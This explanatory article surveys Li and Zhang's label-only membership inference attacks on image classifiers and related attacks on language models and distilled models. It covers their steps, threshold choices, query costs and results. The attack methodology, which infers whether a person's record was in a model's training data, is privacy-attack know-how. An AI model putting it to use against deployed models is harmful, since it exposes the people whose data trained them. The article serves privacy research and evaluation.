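# Li and Zhang's label-only membership inference attacks (CCS 2021)

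## Membership inference and models that return only a label

Membership inference is an attack on the privacy of a machine-learning model's training data. The attacker already has a record, such as a photograph or a patient's file, and tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. Li and Zhang (2021), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, showed that an attacker can find this out even when an image classifier returns only a predicted label. Their transfer attack trains a local imitation of the classifier and inspects the imitation. Their boundary attack measures how much an image has to change before its predicted label changes.

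Zheng Li and Yang Zhang both worked at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany. CISPA lists Zhang as faculty since 2020, and Li was Zhang's doctoral student. According to Li's dissertation, the label-only idea, the design and the experiments were Li's own, and both authors took part in the writing.

Li posted the first version, *Label-Leaks*, on 30 July 2020. It covered six datasets and used the names "transfer-based" and "perturbation-based" for the two attacks. Revisions followed in January and September 2021, and the paper appeared under its present title, with four datasets, at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) in November 2021. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2021), Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues worked on the same problem at the same time and developed an attack much like the boundary attack. Li and Zhang acknowledge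 that work as concurrent and point out that it grants the attacker more knowledge: the target's architecture, its training algorithm, the size of its training set, and a separate dataset for setting the attack's threshold.

### The question and the harm

Li and Zhang define a membership inference attack as a function:

A : x, M, Ω → {0, 1}

Here x is the record in question, and M is the target model, the trained classifier whose training data the attacker wants to learn about. Ω is whatever else the attacker knows. An output of 1 means that x is a member, a record in the target model's training set, and 0 means that it is a non-member. The attack is therefore a binary classifier. Attacks differ in what Ω includes and in how much of the target model's output they need.

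Membership inference can reveal private information about a person even though the attacker already has that person's record. Choquette-Choo and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how cancer patients will react to a drug from their morphological data. The model's prediction doesn't tell an attacker whether a person has cancer. But every record in the training set came from a cancer patient, so an attacker who learns that the person's record was in the set also learns that the person has cancer.

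### Overfitting and confidence scores

A classifier normally computes a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each class. The scores add up to 1, and the predicted label is the class with the highest score. A trained model often does better on its training records than on new records from the same population. This is overfitting, and a common measure of it is the gap between training and test accuracy. An overfitted model also tends to give higher top scores to members (records in its training set) than to non-members. A score-based attack uses that difference to infer membership.

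Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) presented the first attack of this kind on machine-learning models in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They trained several shadow models, local models meant to behave like the target, on data whose membership they knew. They then trained a classifier to tell the shadow models' outputs on members from their outputs on non-members, and applied it to the target's outputs. Against a 100-class model of shopping behaviour, which Google's training service had built with 99.9% training accuracy and 65.9% test accuracy, 93.5% of the records that the attack classified as members were members. Against a two-class model with almost no gap between training accuracy (84.8%) and test accuracy (84.2%), the figure was 50.3%, no better than guessing.

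Overfitting does not fully explain membership leakage. Shokri and colleagues found that one Amazon-trained model leaked less than the Google-trained one despite being more overfitted. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) proved that overfitting is sufficient but not necessary for membership inference. Their counterexample is a training algorithm designed to encode membership information in the model's answers to certain secret queries. The resulting model generalizes almost as well as a normally trained one, yet an attacker who knows the queries can identify the training records almost perfectly.

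### Why hiding the scores looked like a fix

The operator of a classifier can easily defend against score-based attacks by returning only labels. The labels stay the same, so the model loses no accuracy. In Li and Zhang's example, a classifier labels both a member and a non-member "cat", with scores of 0.8 and 0.5, and the two outputs become identical when the scores are removed.

Shokri and colleagues had already tested their attack on models that return only a label. This restriction cut the attack's accuracy from 92% to 66% on a neural network trained on shopping records, and from 83% to 73% on one trained on hospital stays. Guessing would score 50%, so a good part of the leak remained. They attributed it to the model mislabelling members and non-members in different ways.

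Li and Zhang warn that if auditors use only score-based attacks, a model that hides its scores will pass, and its owner may declare it private too early. They add that real applications rarely show confidence scores, which makes an attack that needs only labels the more realistic threat. A related group of defenses, which Choquette-Choo and colleagues call confidence masking, alters the scores but leaves the labels largely unchanged. These defenses also assume that the labels alone reveal little.

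Li and Zhang call attacks in which the attacker sees only the label "decision-based". Choquette-Choo and colleagues call them "label-only", a name that has since spread beyond classifiers. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) uses it for attacks on language models in which the attacker sees only the generated text.

### The gap attack

The simplest label-only attack needs one query. The attacker submits the record, compares the predicted label with the true one, and classifies the record as a member if they match. Li and Zhang call this the baseline attack, while Choquette-Choo and colleagues named it the gap attack because its accuracy depends only on the gap between training and test accuracy.

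The formula takes one step to derive. Suppose that half of the test records are members. The attack is right about a member whenever the model classifies it correctly, which happens at the rate of the training accuracy. It is right about a non-member whenever the model gets it wrong, at a rate of 1 minus the test accuracy. The average of the two is

attack accuracy = 1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2

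With no gap, the attack scores 50%. Choquette-Choo and colleagues measured 83.5% against a model trained on 30,000 images from CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs. That score corresponds to a gap of 67 percentage points under the formula (0.5 + 0.67/2 = 0.835).

The idea goes back to Yeom and colleagues, who stated it more generally. Their attacker answers "non-member" with a probability proportional to the model's loss on the record, which measures how wrong the prediction is. If the loss is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, the answer is no longer random and the method is the gap attack. They proved that the gap attack's advantage, the share of members it flags as members minus the share of non-members it flags, equals the model's average generalization gap.

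The attack's weakness is that it cannot tell a member from a non-member when the model labels both correctly, as with the two cats. It flags both, so its false positive rate equals the model's test accuracy. If a model has 100% training accuracy and 90% test accuracy, the attack flags every member and nine out of ten non-members, and its overall accuracy is 55%. The higher the model's test accuracy, the weaker a flag is as evidence of membership.

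Shokri and colleagues' label-only result on shopping records looks much the same. Their attack found 99% of the members, but only 60% of the records it flagged were members. On a balanced test, that means it also flagged about 66% of the non-members, matching the model's 66% test accuracy. Without the scores, their more elaborate method did about as well as the gap attack would have.

For this reason, a label-only attack shows something new only if it beats the gap attack, which *XposedMIA* (2026) still describes as a widely used baseline for label-only work. Choquette-Choo and colleagues argue that an attacker who wants to do better must query the target model more, because a single label reveals so little.

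### What each attacker must know

Li and Zhang list what each kind of attack requires as follows. "Sometimes" means that only some of the published score-based attacks have the requirement.

| Attack | Target's architecture | Data from the same distribution | Shadow model | Confidence scores | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based attacks | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes | yes | yes |
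| Gap attack | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Transfer attack | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Boundary attack | no | no | no | no | yes |

The "yes" for data in the gap attack's row is odd, because both papers describe a rule that uses only the predicted and true labels. The entry may reflect the formal setting of Yeom and colleagues, in which every attacker receives the data distribution whether or not the attack uses it. The table also omits the record's true label, which all three label-only attacks take as input.

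The boundary attack requires the least prior knowledge. Li and Zhang called its setting the strictest they knew of for membership inference. They had in mind attackers who cannot easily collect data resembling a private training set, such as one of medical images.

### Datasets and target models

The experiments use four image datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. GTSRB contains more than 50,000 pictures of 43 kinds of traffic sign, which Li and Zhang resized to 64 by 64 pixels. Face contains about 13,000 portraits from the web. Li and Zhang kept only the 19 people with more than 40 pictures each, and treated each person as a class.

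The target models are small convolutional networks for image recognition, with four convolutional layers, four pooling layers and two hidden layers of 256 units. Li and Zhang trained each model for 200 passes over its data. To vary the amount of overfitting, they trained six target models per dataset, M-0 to M-5, each on fewer images than the last, following Shokri and colleagues.

| Dataset | Training images, M-0 to M-5 | Non-members for testing | Images set aside for the shadow model |
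|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,000; 2,000; 1,500; 1,000; 500; 100 | 1,000 | 46,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7,000; 6,000; 5,000; 4,000; 3,000; 2,000 | 1,000 | 42,000 |
| GTSRB | 600; 500; 400; 300; 200; 100 | 500 | 38,109 |
| Face | 350; 300; 250; 200; 150; 100 | 100 | 1,417 |

These training sets are tiny. M-5 on CIFAR-10 had about ten images per class, or a hundred in total, and 200 passes are plenty for a network to memorize that many. The attacker had 46,000 images for the transfer attack. Such conditions favour membership inference, though they were common in the field at the time. Choquette-Choo and colleagues note that earlier work had almost exclusively studied small datasets and highly overfitted models, and they largely did the same so that their results would be comparable.

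### Measuring success

Most attacks give each record a score, and the attacker picks a threshold above which a record counts as a member. Lowering the threshold identifies more members but also mislabels more non-members. Li and Zhang mainly report the AUC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a higher membership score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the scores separate members from non-members perfectly. Li and Zhang tested on equal numbers of members and non-members.

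For a yes-or-no rule like the gap attack, the AUC equals the accuracy on a balanced test, so we can use it to calculate how overfitted the target models were. Li and Zhang report an AUC of 0.815 for the gap attack against M-5 on CIFAR-10. This implies a gap of 63 percentage points between training and test accuracy, so the model labelled at most 37% of new images correctly.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argued that accuracy and AUC are the wrong measures for privacy because both are averages. They compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have the same accuracy, but the first destroys the privacy of a few people and the second is practically useless. AUC also obscures this difference.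 The first attack's AUC is only about 0.51, and more than half of a typical AUC comes from thresholds at which the attacker would wrongly label most non-members as members.

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, which is the share of members an attack finds when it mislabels very few non-members, for instance 0.1%, as members. This measure can disagree badly with balanced accuracy on real models. They tested a simple score-based attack, which calls a record a member if the model's loss on it is low, against a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% test accuracy. The attack's balanced accuracy was 60%, above the 50% expected from guessing. But it reliably recognized only non-members. Among the 1% of records it rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time, and at a false positive rate of 0.1% it found no members.

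The argument is strong where the harm falls on individuals, as in the cancer example, and Carlini and colleagues list label-only attacks, including Li and Zhang's, among the results that need checking by the stricter measure. The 2021 test sets were too small for that check. With 1,000 non-members, a false positive rate of 0.1% allows only one false positive, and with the Face dataset's 100 non-members, one false positive already gives a rate of 1%.

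## The transfer attack, which trains a local imitation of the model

In the transfer attack, the attacker can't see the target model's confidence scores, so they train a shadow model whose scores they can see. Li and Zhang assume that the attacker has a shadow dataset drawn from the same distribution as the target's training data.

### The four steps

1. The attacker sends every record in the shadow dataset to the target model and keeps the predicted labels. Any true labels are irrelevant here, because the aim is to copy the target's behaviour, mistakes included.
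2. The attacker chooses an architecture for the shadow model. The task itself suggests one, such as a convolutional network for images. Li and Zhang used the target's own architecture in their main experiments and tried others separately.
3. The attacker trains the shadow model on the relabelled records in the ordinary way.
4. The attacker feeds the candidate record to the shadow model, computes the cross-entropy loss, and calls the record a member if the loss is below a threshold.

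The loss is

loss = −Σᵢ 1ᵢ log(pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the shadow model's confidence score for class i, and 1ᵢ is 1 for the record's true class and 0 for every other class. Only one term survives, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the score for the true class.

Suppose the target model correctly labels two photographs "cat". The shadow model gives "cat" a score of 0.9 for the first and 0.3 for the second, so the losses are −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 and −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.20. With a loss threshold of 0.5, the attacker calls the first photograph a member and the second a non-member. The gap attack would call both members because the target model labels both correctly.

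Li and Zhang suggest setting the threshold by treating part of the shadow dataset as known non-members. Those records would have to be excluded from the shadow model's training, because otherwise their losses would be unusually low.

### How membership reaches a model that never saw the record

The shadow model never trains on the candidate, even if the candidate is a member, so it can only pick up signs of membership from the target's labels for other records. Li and Zhang hypothesize that if the target behaves differently on members and non-members, a good enough imitation will too.

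They tested this first by plotting the shadow models' losses for M-0 and M-5, the least and most overfitted targets, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The losses of members and non-members had clearly different distributions. They also estimated each image's certified radius, a lower bound on how far the image can change before the model's label does. For each shadow model, the table shows how much larger the average radius was for members than for non-members:

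| Target imitated | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| M-0 | 0.0091 | 0.0052 |
| M-1 | 0.0357 | 0.0079 |
| M-2 | −0.0047 | 0.0109 |
| M-3 | 0.0510 | 0.0074 |
| M-4 | 0.0106 | 0.0007 |
| M-5 | 0.0973 | 0.0089 |

Members have the larger average radius in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception is M-2 on CIFAR-10, where members have the larger average in the target (0.1398, compared with 0.1170 for non-members) but the smaller one in the imitation. The transfer attack still reached an AUC of 0.75 against that target, compared with 0.705 for the gap attack, so the loss carries some information that the average radius does not.

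Independent support comes from work on distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model's predictions. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, showed that a student can expose the teacher's training records even when those records are absent from the student's own training data. For one picture of a red parrot, they inferred with 73% accuracy whether a teacher had trained on it, using only predictions on ten other images. Only two of the ten showed birds, and the most informative images were of other things with similar red hues. Training on the parrot had shifted the model's predictions for those images slightly toward "bird". The researchers had first removed 5,275 duplicates from CIFAR-10, so copies of the teacher's images in the student's data are an unlikely explanation.

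Distillation gave many of the teacher's records almost no protection, although it did lower the attack's average accuracy. Accuracy could not have risen, because the student is computed from the teacher's outputs and an attack on it can't extract more about the teacher's data than an attack on the teacher could. However, these students were trained on full confidence scores, and the main attacks used 100 shadow models for calibration. Li and Zhang's shadow models were trained only on labels, which makes their result more surprising.

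Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) later found the same leak in language models. In *Leaky Students*, they studied student models that learn to match a teacher's word-by-word probabilities on text the students write themselves. The students revealed which private records the teacher was given while training them. The attack needs the student's probabilities, so it is not label-only.

### Results on the four image datasets

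Li and Zhang's transfer attack reached an AUC of 0.94 against M-5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.815 for the gap attack. It also did better than the gap attack on GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset, but only about as well on CIFAR-100 and Face.

The CIFAR-10 result cannot come only from copying the target's mistakes. M-5 mislabelled about 63% of non-members if it labelled all its training images correctly. Even if the shadow model ranked all of those non-members below every member, it would still have to rank a random member above a random correctly labelled non-member about 84% of the time to reach 0.94 overall (0.63 + 0.37 × 0.84 ≈ 0.94). The gap attack cannot separate these pairs. But the sample is very small, with only 100 members.

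Li and Zhang attribute the weaker results on CIFAR-100 and Face to relatively small shadow datasets, which roughly fits the counts. Depending on the target, the attacker had 15 to 460 shadow images per training image on CIFAR-10 and 64 to 381 on GTSRB, but only 6 to 21 on CIFAR-100 and 4 to 14 on Face. CIFAR-10 and GTSRB also had more shadow images per class, about 4,600 and 890, compared with 420 on CIFAR-100 and 75 on Face. The experiments don't separate the effect of shadow images per training image from that of shadow images per class.

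Li and Zhang also varied the shadow dataset from 5,000 to 42,000 images and the shadow model from 0.86 million to 4.86 million parameters. The target, M-0, was trained on 7,000 CIFAR-100 images and had 3.84 million parameters. More shadow data made the attack stronger, but small shadow models with little data still did well, and the shadow model didn't need to closely match the target's architecture. These results favor the attacker, although the simpler gap attack did about as well on CIFAR-100.

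The choice of loss matters more. Earlier score-based attacks also used the maximum confidence score and the entropy, which measures how evenly the scores are spread over the classes. Neither uses the true label. If the shadow model is 95% sure that a non-member photograph of a cat shows a dog, its high confidence makes the photograph look like a member. But if it gives "cat" a score of 0.02, the loss is 3.9, which correctly makes the photograph look like a non-member. Loss gave the highest AUC against every target tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In Li and Zhang's plots of one shadow model, members lay only slightly farther from the decision boundary than non-members the model labelled correctly, but the non-members it mislabelled had distinctly higher losses, which may explain why the true label helps so much.

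### Cost, and later attacks that use imitation

In the transfer attack, the attacker queries the target only to label the shadow dataset, which takes 46,000 queries for CIFAR-10, one per image. The shadow model then trains for 200 passes over the data, and testing candidates requires no further queries to the target. The gap attack needs one query per candidate, so it uses more queries than the transfer attack only if the attacker tests more than 46,000 candidates. The transfer attack also has the advantage that the target's operator never sees the candidate records.

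Later attacks also imitate the target model but use the imitation differently. *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory* (2022), which Zhang co-wrote, distils a local copy of the target and tracks a record's loss as the copy trains. Its label-only version treats the target's predicted labels as the true labels, as the transfer attack does. *OSLO* (2024) uses local surrogate models to craft a single query to the target, and reports much higher precision than all earlier label-only attacks. In *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (2025), Du, Chen and colleagues replace the hundreds of independent shadow models used in leading attacks with a few close imitations of the target, and report better results with under 5% of the computation.

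### LoMime: extracting the model with fewer data

The shadow dataset is the transfer attack's most demanding requirement. *LoMime* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) largely replaces it with model extraction, which copies a model by querying it. The attacker starts with a small auxiliary dataset, has the target model label it, and trains a first surrogate on the results. In each following round, the attacker makes altered copies of the auxiliary records and selects a varied set of copies that the surrogate is uncertain about, favouring those close to its worst past errors. The target labels the selected copies, and the attacker trains the surrogate again.

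The auxiliary dataset in Li and Zhang's experiments is about 10% of the size of the target's training set, although they describe the method as data-free. They say starting from purely synthetic records would probably take more queries.

They tested the attack on records of locations, purchases and Texas hospital stays. The target models had nearly 100% training accuracy and test accuracies between 51% and 65%. The last column below applies the gap attack's formula to those figures, assuming a balanced test.

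| Dataset | Attack accuracy on the surrogate (queries used to build it) | Same attack on the target | Gap attack, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.597 (1,000); 0.783 (10,000); 0.883 (100,000) | 0.887 | 0.70 |
| Purchase | 0.563 (10,000); 0.680 (100,000); 0.850 (1 million) | 0.849 | 0.67 |
| Texas | 0.529 (10,000); 0.709 (100,000); 0.766 (1 million) | 0.810 | 0.74 |

Oksuz and colleagues say that the attack's accuracy comes within one percentage point of attacking the target directly, using only as many queries as a direct attack would need to test about 1% of the training set. This comparison assumes that a direct attack uses 10,000 queries per record, so a million queries would test 100 records, or 1% of the 10,000 in the Purchase and Texas training sets. The accuracy claim holds for Location and Purchase but not for Texas, where the surrogate falls 4.4 points short. On Texas,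 a million queries also improve on the gap attack by less than three points. Oksuz and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.850 with 100,000 queries when discussing Purchase, but their results table lists 0.850 for a million queries and 0.680 for 100,000.

The stated decision rule is also reversed. LoMime uses a record's distance from the surrogate's decision boundary, as in Li and Zhang's boundary attack, rather than the surrogate's loss. Li and Zhang call a record a member if that distance is large. Oksuz and colleagues write, both in words and as a formula, that a record is a member if the distance is at or below a threshold, which they set to the largest distance among random samples. If members do lie farther from the boundary, this rule would do worse than guessing. The reported accuracies are well above 50%, and the experiments used a standard implementation from the Adversarial Robustness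 Toolbox, an open-source library, so the mistake is probably in the description rather than the results.

Oksuz and colleagues also tested defenses on Location. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any single record can change the model, reduced the surrogate attack's AUC from 0.896 to 0.735 at its strongest setting. L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights, reduced it only to 0.830 but raised the target's test accuracy from 0.608 to 0.666.

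### Language models that return only text

Label-only attacks on large language models have only the generated text to go on, and few attackers could afford to train a local imitation of such a model. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, instead estimate the probabilities behind the text. Their attack, PETAL, works through a text token by token (a token is a word or part of a word):

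1. The attacker gives the target the beginning of the text and looks only at the first token it generates. Later tokens are less useful because one wrong guess can send the whole continuation off course.
2. A separate language tool scores how close in meaning that token is to the real next token. If the text reads "We all love", a guess of "like" after "We all" suggests a higher probability for "love" than a guess of "hate" would.
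3. A straight-line formula converts the similarity into an estimated log-probability. The attacker fits this line beforehand on GPT-2 XL, an older open model whose probabilities are visible.
4. The attacker averages the estimates into a perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to the model, and calls the text a member if the perplexity is low.

On WikiMIA, a benchmark that separates members from non-members by date, PETAL's AUC was between 0.58 and 0.64 on four open models. An attack using the real perplexity scored in the same range, so hiding the probabilities protected very little. Neither attack was strong, though, and at a false positive rate of 1%, PETAL identified at most 4.9% of members. Its average AUC was 0.65 to 0.67 on MIMIR, whose members and non-members are more closely matched. It scored 0.67 on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and 0.61 on Gemini 1.5 Flash, with membership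 inferred from dates because the training data are secret. Fine-tuning on a small dataset leaves a stronger trace, and PETAL reached 0.87 on a model fine-tuned on medical conversations.

PETAL works in the same label-only setting as the transfer attack but is not based on it. Its surrogate, GPT-2 XL, is not trained on the target's outputs and is used only to obtain the conversion formula. In the PETAL paper, He et al. credit the idea of a surrogate to the shadow models of Shokri et al. They mention Li and Zhang only among attacks that make adversarial changes to the input, which they consider unsuitable for text generators.

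*Have You Ever Seen Them?*, from June 2026, is less closely related to the transfer attack. It tests whether a model's training data included information about a particular person or organisation, and uses no shadow or surrogate model. The attacker gives the model a name, with a list of related names as clues, and asks who the person is. The attacker then repeats the question with the clues reordered, partly omitted or partly falsified, or with a different randomness setting. If the answers agree closely, the attacker infers that the training data included information about the person. This takes at most 25 queries per name.

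The method reached an AUC of 0.97 for people on OpenLLaMA-7B, where PETAL scored 0.80, and up to 0.938 on Qwen2.5-72B. But the test was easier than the task would be in practice. The non-members were invented people, with names spliced from two real ones and clues taken from unrelated Wikipedia pages. Qwen's responses often described the clues as looking like a random assortment. An attacker would more often need to recognize that a real person with a coherent set of clues is missing from the training data, and the experiments include no such people.

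## The boundary attack, which measures how hard a label is to change

The transfer attack needs thousands of images that resemble the target model's training data. Li and Zhang designed the boundary attack for an attacker who has none. The attacker alters the candidate record until the model gives it a different label. If this takes a large change, the attacker treats that as a sign that the record was in the training data.

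### Why distance can stand in for confidence

Choquette-Choo and colleagues explain the idea with logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. Its confidence in the first class is

h(x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. The predicted label changes where the confidence is 0.5, which is where w·x + b = 0. For a record in the first class, the distance to that boundary is

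distance = (w·x + b)/‖w‖ = σ⁻¹(h(x))/‖w‖

The length of the weight vector, ‖w‖, is the same for every record, so distance and confidence always rise together. If ‖w‖ is 2, a confidence of 0.8 corresponds to a distance of 0.69, and a confidence of 0.99 to a distance of 2.30. An attacker who can measure the distance therefore doesn't need the confidence score.

Deep networks have curved boundaries, so the relation is no longer exact. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expect it to hold approximately, because earlier work suggests that such networks are almost linear near the data. Li and Zhang instead reason from overfitting that if a model is more confident about its training records, their labels should be harder to change. They illustrate this with four CIFAR-10 images and the target M-0. For each image, they averaged the cross-entropy between the model's scores and each label it had not predicted,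 which is high when the model gives those labels low probability. The averages were 4.49 and 4.23 for two members, and 1.22 and 2.18 for two non-members.

### How the attack works

1. The attacker submits the record. If the target mislabels it, no change is necessary and the distance is 0. Otherwise, the attacker uses a search algorithm, HopSkipJump or QEBA, to find a similar image with a different label.
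2. The attacker measures the difference between the two images.
3. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the attacker calls the record a member.

Both algorithms come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) showed how to search for these inputs using labels alone. The search starts from an image, possibly random noise, that the model labels differently from the original. It then uses binary search to find the blend of the two images at which the label changes.

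The next task is to find out which way the boundary faces. The algorithm adds many tiny random changes to the boundary image and queries the model on each result. It then averages the changes:

direction ≈ (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu) u

Each u is one of B random directions, δ is a small step, and φ is +1 if the label differs from the original and −1 otherwise. The average points roughly at right angles to the boundary, away from the original label's region. The algorithm steps in that direction and then searches back towards the original image, which usually gives a boundary point closer to that image. It repeats this until it runs out of queries.

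Chen and colleagues proved that an idealized version of the attack, with exact directions, converges to a point where the line from the original image meets the boundary at a right angle. A curved boundary can have several such points, and the search may miss the nearest, so the distance it finds is an upper limit on the true distance to the boundary. Xu and Tan argue in *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) that the measured distance depends strongly on the random starting image.

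Against M-5 on CIFAR-10, the average L2 change was 1.0755 for members and 0.1102 for non-members. L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared changes in pixel values. If those values run from 0 to 1, these averages correspond to typical changes per value of about 2% and 0.2% of the brightness range.

Part of that contrast comes from mistakes the gap attack already exploits. M-5's gap-attack score implies that it mislabelled about 63% of non-members, and the algorithm gives each of them a distance of 0. If the reported average includes those zeros, the correctly labelled non-members average about 0.30. That is still less than a third of the members' average, so the distances separate records that the gap attack cannot tell apart.

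### Distance measures and query counts

Li and Zhang compared L2 with three other ways to measure the change. L0 counts the altered values, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, and L∞ is the largest single change. Against M-1 on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.897 for L1, 0.896 for L2 and 0.903 for L∞, but only 0.741 for L0. QEBA gave the same pattern. L0 probably does badly because these searches spread small changes over most of the image, so the count varies little between records. Li and Zhang advise using whichever distance the search minimizes.

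Li and Zhang allowed 15,000 queries per record for HopSkipJump and 7,000 for QEBA. In a separate test on the M-5 targets, the HopSkipJump results stopped improving after about 2,500 queries. Choquette-Choo and colleagues also needed about 2,500 queries for their version to match an attack with full access to the model, and they estimated the cost at $0.25 per record.

With only 131 queries, Li and Zhang still measured an AUC of 0.8228 on CIFAR-10 and 0.9266 on CIFAR-100. They concluded that limiting queries would probably not be a suitable defense. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), who include both Zheng Li and Yang Zhang, seem to disagree. In *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries*, they report that distances measured with fewer than 1,000 queries are unreliable. In one of their examples, a member's distance after 500 queries was 0.426 and a non-member's was 0.570,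 though the member's should be larger. After 1,000 queries, the member's distance was 0.490 and the non-member's was 0.109.

The two results are compatible. The gap attack, which uses a single query, had an AUC of 0.815 against the same CIFAR-10 target, so using 131 queries raised the AUC by only 0.008. One round of HopSkipJump takes 125 queries in the 2025 experiments, which suggests that the search had barely begun. Nearly all of the early success on CIFAR-10 could therefore come from images that M-5 mislabelled. The 2025 examples come from a network with 75.6% test accuracy, which labels most non-members correctly, so the attacker must rely on the distances. But the 1,000-query figure is based on four example images, and in the same experiments the 2021 attack did best against another network at about 700 queries.

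Choquette-Choo and colleagues also tried a cruder measurement, adding random noise to many copies of a record and counting how often the label stayed correct. With fewer than 300 queries, this beat their other label-only attacks. It also works on tables of yes-or-no values, where the attacker flips random entries. With 10,000 queries per record, it was 87.4% accurate on shopping records (the gap attack scored 67.1%) and 80.3% accurate on Texas hospital stays (the gap attack scored 73.9%). On the Adult census dataset, both attacks scored 58.7%.

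### Setting the threshold with random images

An attacker with no shadow data still has to decide how large a distance indicates membership. In Li and Zhang's method, the attacker generates images with random pixels, which are almost certainly non-members, and runs HopSkipJump on each one. The attacker then sets the threshold at the cutoff for the largest t percent of the distances.

Li and Zhang tested this with 100 random images on the M-5 target for each dataset, using the F1 score, which combines the share of members found with the share of membership predictions that are correct. The score was high and fairly even for t between 30% and 80%, so an attacker wouldn't need to choose t precisely. However, M-5 is the most overfitted target and leaves the widest margin for error. Random noise also looks nothing like a real non-member photograph, so its distances may not fall in a useful range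 on other models. At the full budget of 15,000 queries per image, the procedure takes up to 1.5 million queries, but the attacker runs it only once per target.

The public Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes a boundary attack based on HopSkipJump in its *art.attacks.inference.membership_inference* module, which cites both 2021 papers. One function sets the threshold from records whose membership the user knows. Another uses random samples, as Li and Zhang proposed, with defaults of 100 samples and the top 50%. The toolbox treats distances above the threshold as signs of membership, which supports the view that LoMime's reversed rule is a mistake in its description.

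### Evidence that members lie farther from the boundary

HopSkipJump finds one path to the boundary. For a separate check, Li and Zhang estimated the certified radius, the lower bound on boundary distance that they also used for the shadow models. Exact distances are hard to compute for a neural network, so they used randomized smoothing. The method adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and lets the model's labels for the copies vote. If the true label wins, the certified radius is

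CR = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)]

where p is the true label's share of the vote, q is the largest share of any other label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give a radius of 0.64, while shares of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.13. The guarantee strictly applies to the voting classifier, so the radius is indirect evidence about the target itself.

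For M-5 on CIFAR-10, the average radius was 0.1814 for members and 0.0909 for non-members, a difference of 0.0905. The table gives this difference for every target model, and a positive number means that members have the larger average:

| Target | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB | Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-0 | 0.0191 | 0.0035 | 0.0090 | −0.0036 |
| M-1 | 0.0419 | 0.0054 | 0.0143 | 0.0100 |
| M-2 | 0.0228 | 0.0076 | 0.0229 | 0.0095 |
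| M-3 | 0.0618 | 0.0005 | 0.0082 | 0.0191 |
| M-4 | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | 0.0036 | 0.0100 |
| M-5 | 0.0905 | 0.0077 | 0.0079 | 0.0132 |

Members have the larger average in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception is M-0 on Face, the least overfitted target for that dataset, where members average 0.0571 and non-members 0.0607. Li and Zhang also say that the difference generally grows with overfitting, but the table supports this only weakly. On CIFAR-10 the difference almost disappears for M-4, and on GTSRB it is largest for M-2.

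Individual records can differ from the average, and some later results reverse the pattern. *XposedMIA* estimates boundary distance from the explanations that some services return with a label, and in some cases non-members had larger estimates than members. The attacker therefore uses a small set of records with known membership, as few as about 30, to learn which direction indicates membership. These estimates depend on the explanation method as well as the model, so they don't directly contradict the 2021 measurements.

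### Why one threshold fails

Boundary distance also depends on the image. Suppose a typical photograph of a ship would lie 2.0 from the boundary if the model hadn't trained on it and 2.4 if it had. For an unusual photograph, the distances might be 0.3 and 0.9. Training moves both images away from the boundary, but a threshold of 1.0 would flag only the typical photograph as a member, whether or not the model trained on either one. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the easiest non-members still exceed it.

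*OSLO* shows how serious a drawback this is. Its experiments used networks trained on 25,000 images, far more than Li and Zhang used to train their targets, and tested the attacks on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The figures below are the highest precision each attack reached on CIFAR-10 while finding more than 1% of members. Precision is the share of images identified as members that really are members.

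| Attack | Precision | Queries to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer attack | 60.9% | one per shadow image |
| Boundary attack with HopSkipJump | 64.5% | about 6,000 per record |
| Boundary attack with QEBA | 71.4% | about 6,000 per record |
| OSLO | 96.2% | 1 per record |

At a false positive rate of 0.1% on CIFAR-100, the best earlier label-only attack identified 0.3% of members, while OSLO identified 6.7%. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, that is three members for the earlier attack and 67 for OSLO, with one non-member wrongly identified as a member in each case. The counts are small, but the difference is too large to be due to sampling chance.

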